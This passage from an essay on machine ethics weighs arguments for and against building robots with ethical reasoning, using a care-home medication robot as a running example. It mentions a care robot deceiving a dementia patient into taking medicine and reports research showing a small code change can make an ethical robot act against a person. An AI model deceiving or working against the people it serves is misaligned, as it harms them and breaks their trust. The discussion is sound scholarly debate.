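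**Public trust.** Some machine ethicists expect people to trust robots that have moral principles. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that we rely on objects rather than trust them, since a broken kettle disappoints us but doesn't betray us. They add that it's inconsistent to promote machines as both unpredictable and trustworthy. Formosa and Ryan think we can trust a robot in a different sense if we understand the principles it acts on. But they concede that moral reasoning may reduce trust, for instance if a care robot deceives a patient with dementia to get her to take her medicine. They conclude that trust is generally not a reason for or against building such machines.

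A moral robot could prevent some misuse, for example by refusing to help a burglar. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins doubt that it could recognise misuse reliably. They give the example of a woman who has been drinking and tries to escape a violent partner, but her car won't start because it detects alcohol. Formosa and Ryan reply that this car is a dumb machine, and that one able to consider her situation might do better. That car would still have to find out that she was in danger, and a drunk driver could falsely claim to be in the same situation. An emergency override that records its use might protect her without requiring the car to assess the danger.

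Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also ask whether a robot should fetch an elderly person a fourth glass of wine. Formosa and Ryan think it usually should, as a relative would, because people are allowed to make unhealthy choices.

Robots might behave more morally than people, partly because they don't get tired. The philosopher Eric Dietrich suggested that humanity should leave the planet to machines that would be morally better than we are. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that calling machines "better" assumes there are moral truths to judge them by, that good moral judgment may need emotions, and that people who leave moral decisions to machines may lose the skill of making them. The first objection seems too strong, because a care home doesn't need a theory of moral truth to tell that a robot misses fewer promised reminders than its staff do.

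Formosa and Ryan argue that a car can weigh moral considerations in a split second, when a human driver could only act on instinct. But engineers do much of that weighing earlier, when they choose the car's settings. Formosa and Ryan answer the objection about loss of skill by saying that people would still practise in their relationships with one another. That is less reassuring for nurses, who learn to handle refusals through practice. If the robot deals with 95 of every 100 refusals, a nurse who used to see 200 a year will see 10, and those will probably be the hardest.

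**Understanding morality.** The final reason for building moral machines is that doing so teaches us about ethics. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that ethical theories have little to do with how people actually reason, which depends on emotion and circumstance. Formosa and Ryan cite the Andersons, who claim that their software found a principle of medical ethics that nobody had stated before. The objection is fair if the aim is to explain human psychology, but programming a theory can still reveal what the theory leaves out. For example, Olson's attempt to formalise Kant's test showed how much the result depends on background facts and on how the act is described. A philosopher can make this kind of discovery on a computer, without anyone putting a robot on the market.

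Van Wynsberghe and Robbins call for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills, but would let academics keep studying them. Formosa and Ryan defend careful development for particular uses. The two sides disagree mainly about products. It would be sensible to ban advertising that a robot can reason ethically, since buyers can't check the claim and may rely on it too much. A ban on the machines would be hard to define, because the robot with the list of critical medicines might be exempt while a similar robot that calculated a score would not.

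### Risks of a machine that works

In 2019 Stephen Cave and colleagues at Cambridge listed four risks of giving machines the capacity for ethical reasoning:

- The machine may fail, or someone may turn it into an unethical one.
- It may push aside the values of people who disagree with its makers.
- It may become a being that people can wrong.
- People may lose some of their own moral agency by relying on it.

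The second risk grows with the number of copies. Nurses have different views of refusals, so a resident who dislikes one nurse's approach can talk to another, but if 50 homes install the same robot, one company's view applies in all of them. The third risk would arise only if a robot had something like feelings or interests. Formosa and Ryan say that this would be a reason to minimise its suffering, not a reason against creating it, and they compare creating such a robot to having children. That comparison is weaker for a company that sells its robots, as is the similar reply to Tonkens.

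Vanderelst and Winfield demonstrated the first risk with real robots. A small change to an ethical robot's control software could make it competitive, so that it pursued its own gain at a person's expense, or aggressive, so that it worked against the person. To help people, a robot has to predict what they want and what will harm them, and those predictions are just as useful for harming them. A pill dispenser with a timed lock can fail to open, but it has no model of the resident's wishes for anyone to misuse. A company that adds such a model should therefore protect the robot's software more carefully and set limits on force and dosage that the software can't change.

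### Theories without the people who use them

In *The Use and Abuse of Normative Ethics for Moral Machines* (2023), Stenseke, who had earlier built agents based on virtue ethics, challenges the practice of building machines on normative theories such as consequentialism, deontology or virtue ethics. He argues that these theories succeed among humans because people bring other moral resources to them, and that machines lack the resources that would justify using a theory at all. He expects this to remain true for the foreseeable future.

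Empathy, shared practices and accountability to others are plausible examples of such resources. Suppose a book convinces a nurse that utilitarianism is right. She may argue differently about hospital budgets, but she probably won't start hiding pills in residents' puddings whenever she calculates that it would do more good. The idea disgusts her, her colleagues would object, and she would have to face the resident afterwards. She may change a few habits because of the theory, but the rest keep her from following it into doing something terrible. A robot that maximises well-being has only the theory and whatever numbers its designer supplied.

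This is a strong argument against using a theory as a robot's whole program, but a much weaker one against using theory to guide designers, because designers have these resources. A team can ask what a deontologist would object to in its plan for refused doses, decide that the objection is sound, and change the plan, just as the nurse could. The team must still be careful when turning its conclusion into code, because the robot will apply the rule in situations the team has never seen. Stenseke recommends paying closer attention to how norms work in human practices and designing machines that strengthen the moral resources those practices depend on. For example, a robot that asks a resident why she refused a dose and, with her permission, passes on her answer would strengthen those resources more than one that decides what to do without asking her.

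Language models complicate the argument because they can often predict that people would find the hidden pill repugnant, which substitutes for part of what the nurse knows. But they aren't accountable as she is, since they don't have to face the resident or lose a job over what they did.

### Contesting a robot's decision

People can supply some of that accountability from outside, by challenging what the robot decides. Aijaz, in *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents*, proposes five grounds on which anyone could do so. Applied to the resident whose robot notified the nurse about her insulin, they might produce these complaints:

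| Ground | The resident's complaint |
|---|---|
| Ethical | The robot broke her confidence, although she was competent to refuse |
| Epistemological | It relied on an outdated note that she has dementia |
| Explainable | It gave her no reason for the call |
| Empirical | The nurse came and woke the neighbours, and she still didn't take the dose |
| Evaluative | She had no way to stop the call or give feedback |

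A complaint also specifies the phase of the product's life, such as testing or use, and whether the effects reach one person, family and friends, society or the whole world. Aijaz writes this as P ∩ E ∩ S ⇒ C, where P stands for phases, E for grounds, S for these spheres of influence and C for the contestation. The literal intersection is empty, because no phase is also a ground. The formula makes better sense as a requirement that a complaint specify all three.

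The list is useful because the complaints call for different remedies. The staff can correct an outdated note in a minute, while the ethical complaint may require a new rule. One of Aijaz's examples is a robot vacuum cleaner that mistakes a pet turtle for a pest. This is a failure of knowledge, and the robot needs better recognition more than better values. The demand for explanations is more controversial. Müller reports that some philosophers suspect a double standard, since people can't always give reasons for their decisions either. Still, the resident can question the nurse, and the nurse's answers may change what she does next time.

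Aijaz doesn't say who should judge a complaint or what would make it succeed. This omission matters most for complaints on ethical grounds, which can appeal to any valid theory. A utilitarian could object when the robot accepts a refusal, and a defender of autonomy could object when it doesn't. Aijaz also acknowledges that complaints usually come after a product is in use, when it may already have made millions of decisions, and that the legal route is often unclear.

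Under the last ground, a human's decision must take precedence over the machine's. In the medication case, the resident and the nurse are both human and may disagree, so the care home has to decide in advance whose objection the robot obeys and who will hear the other person's complaint afterwards.
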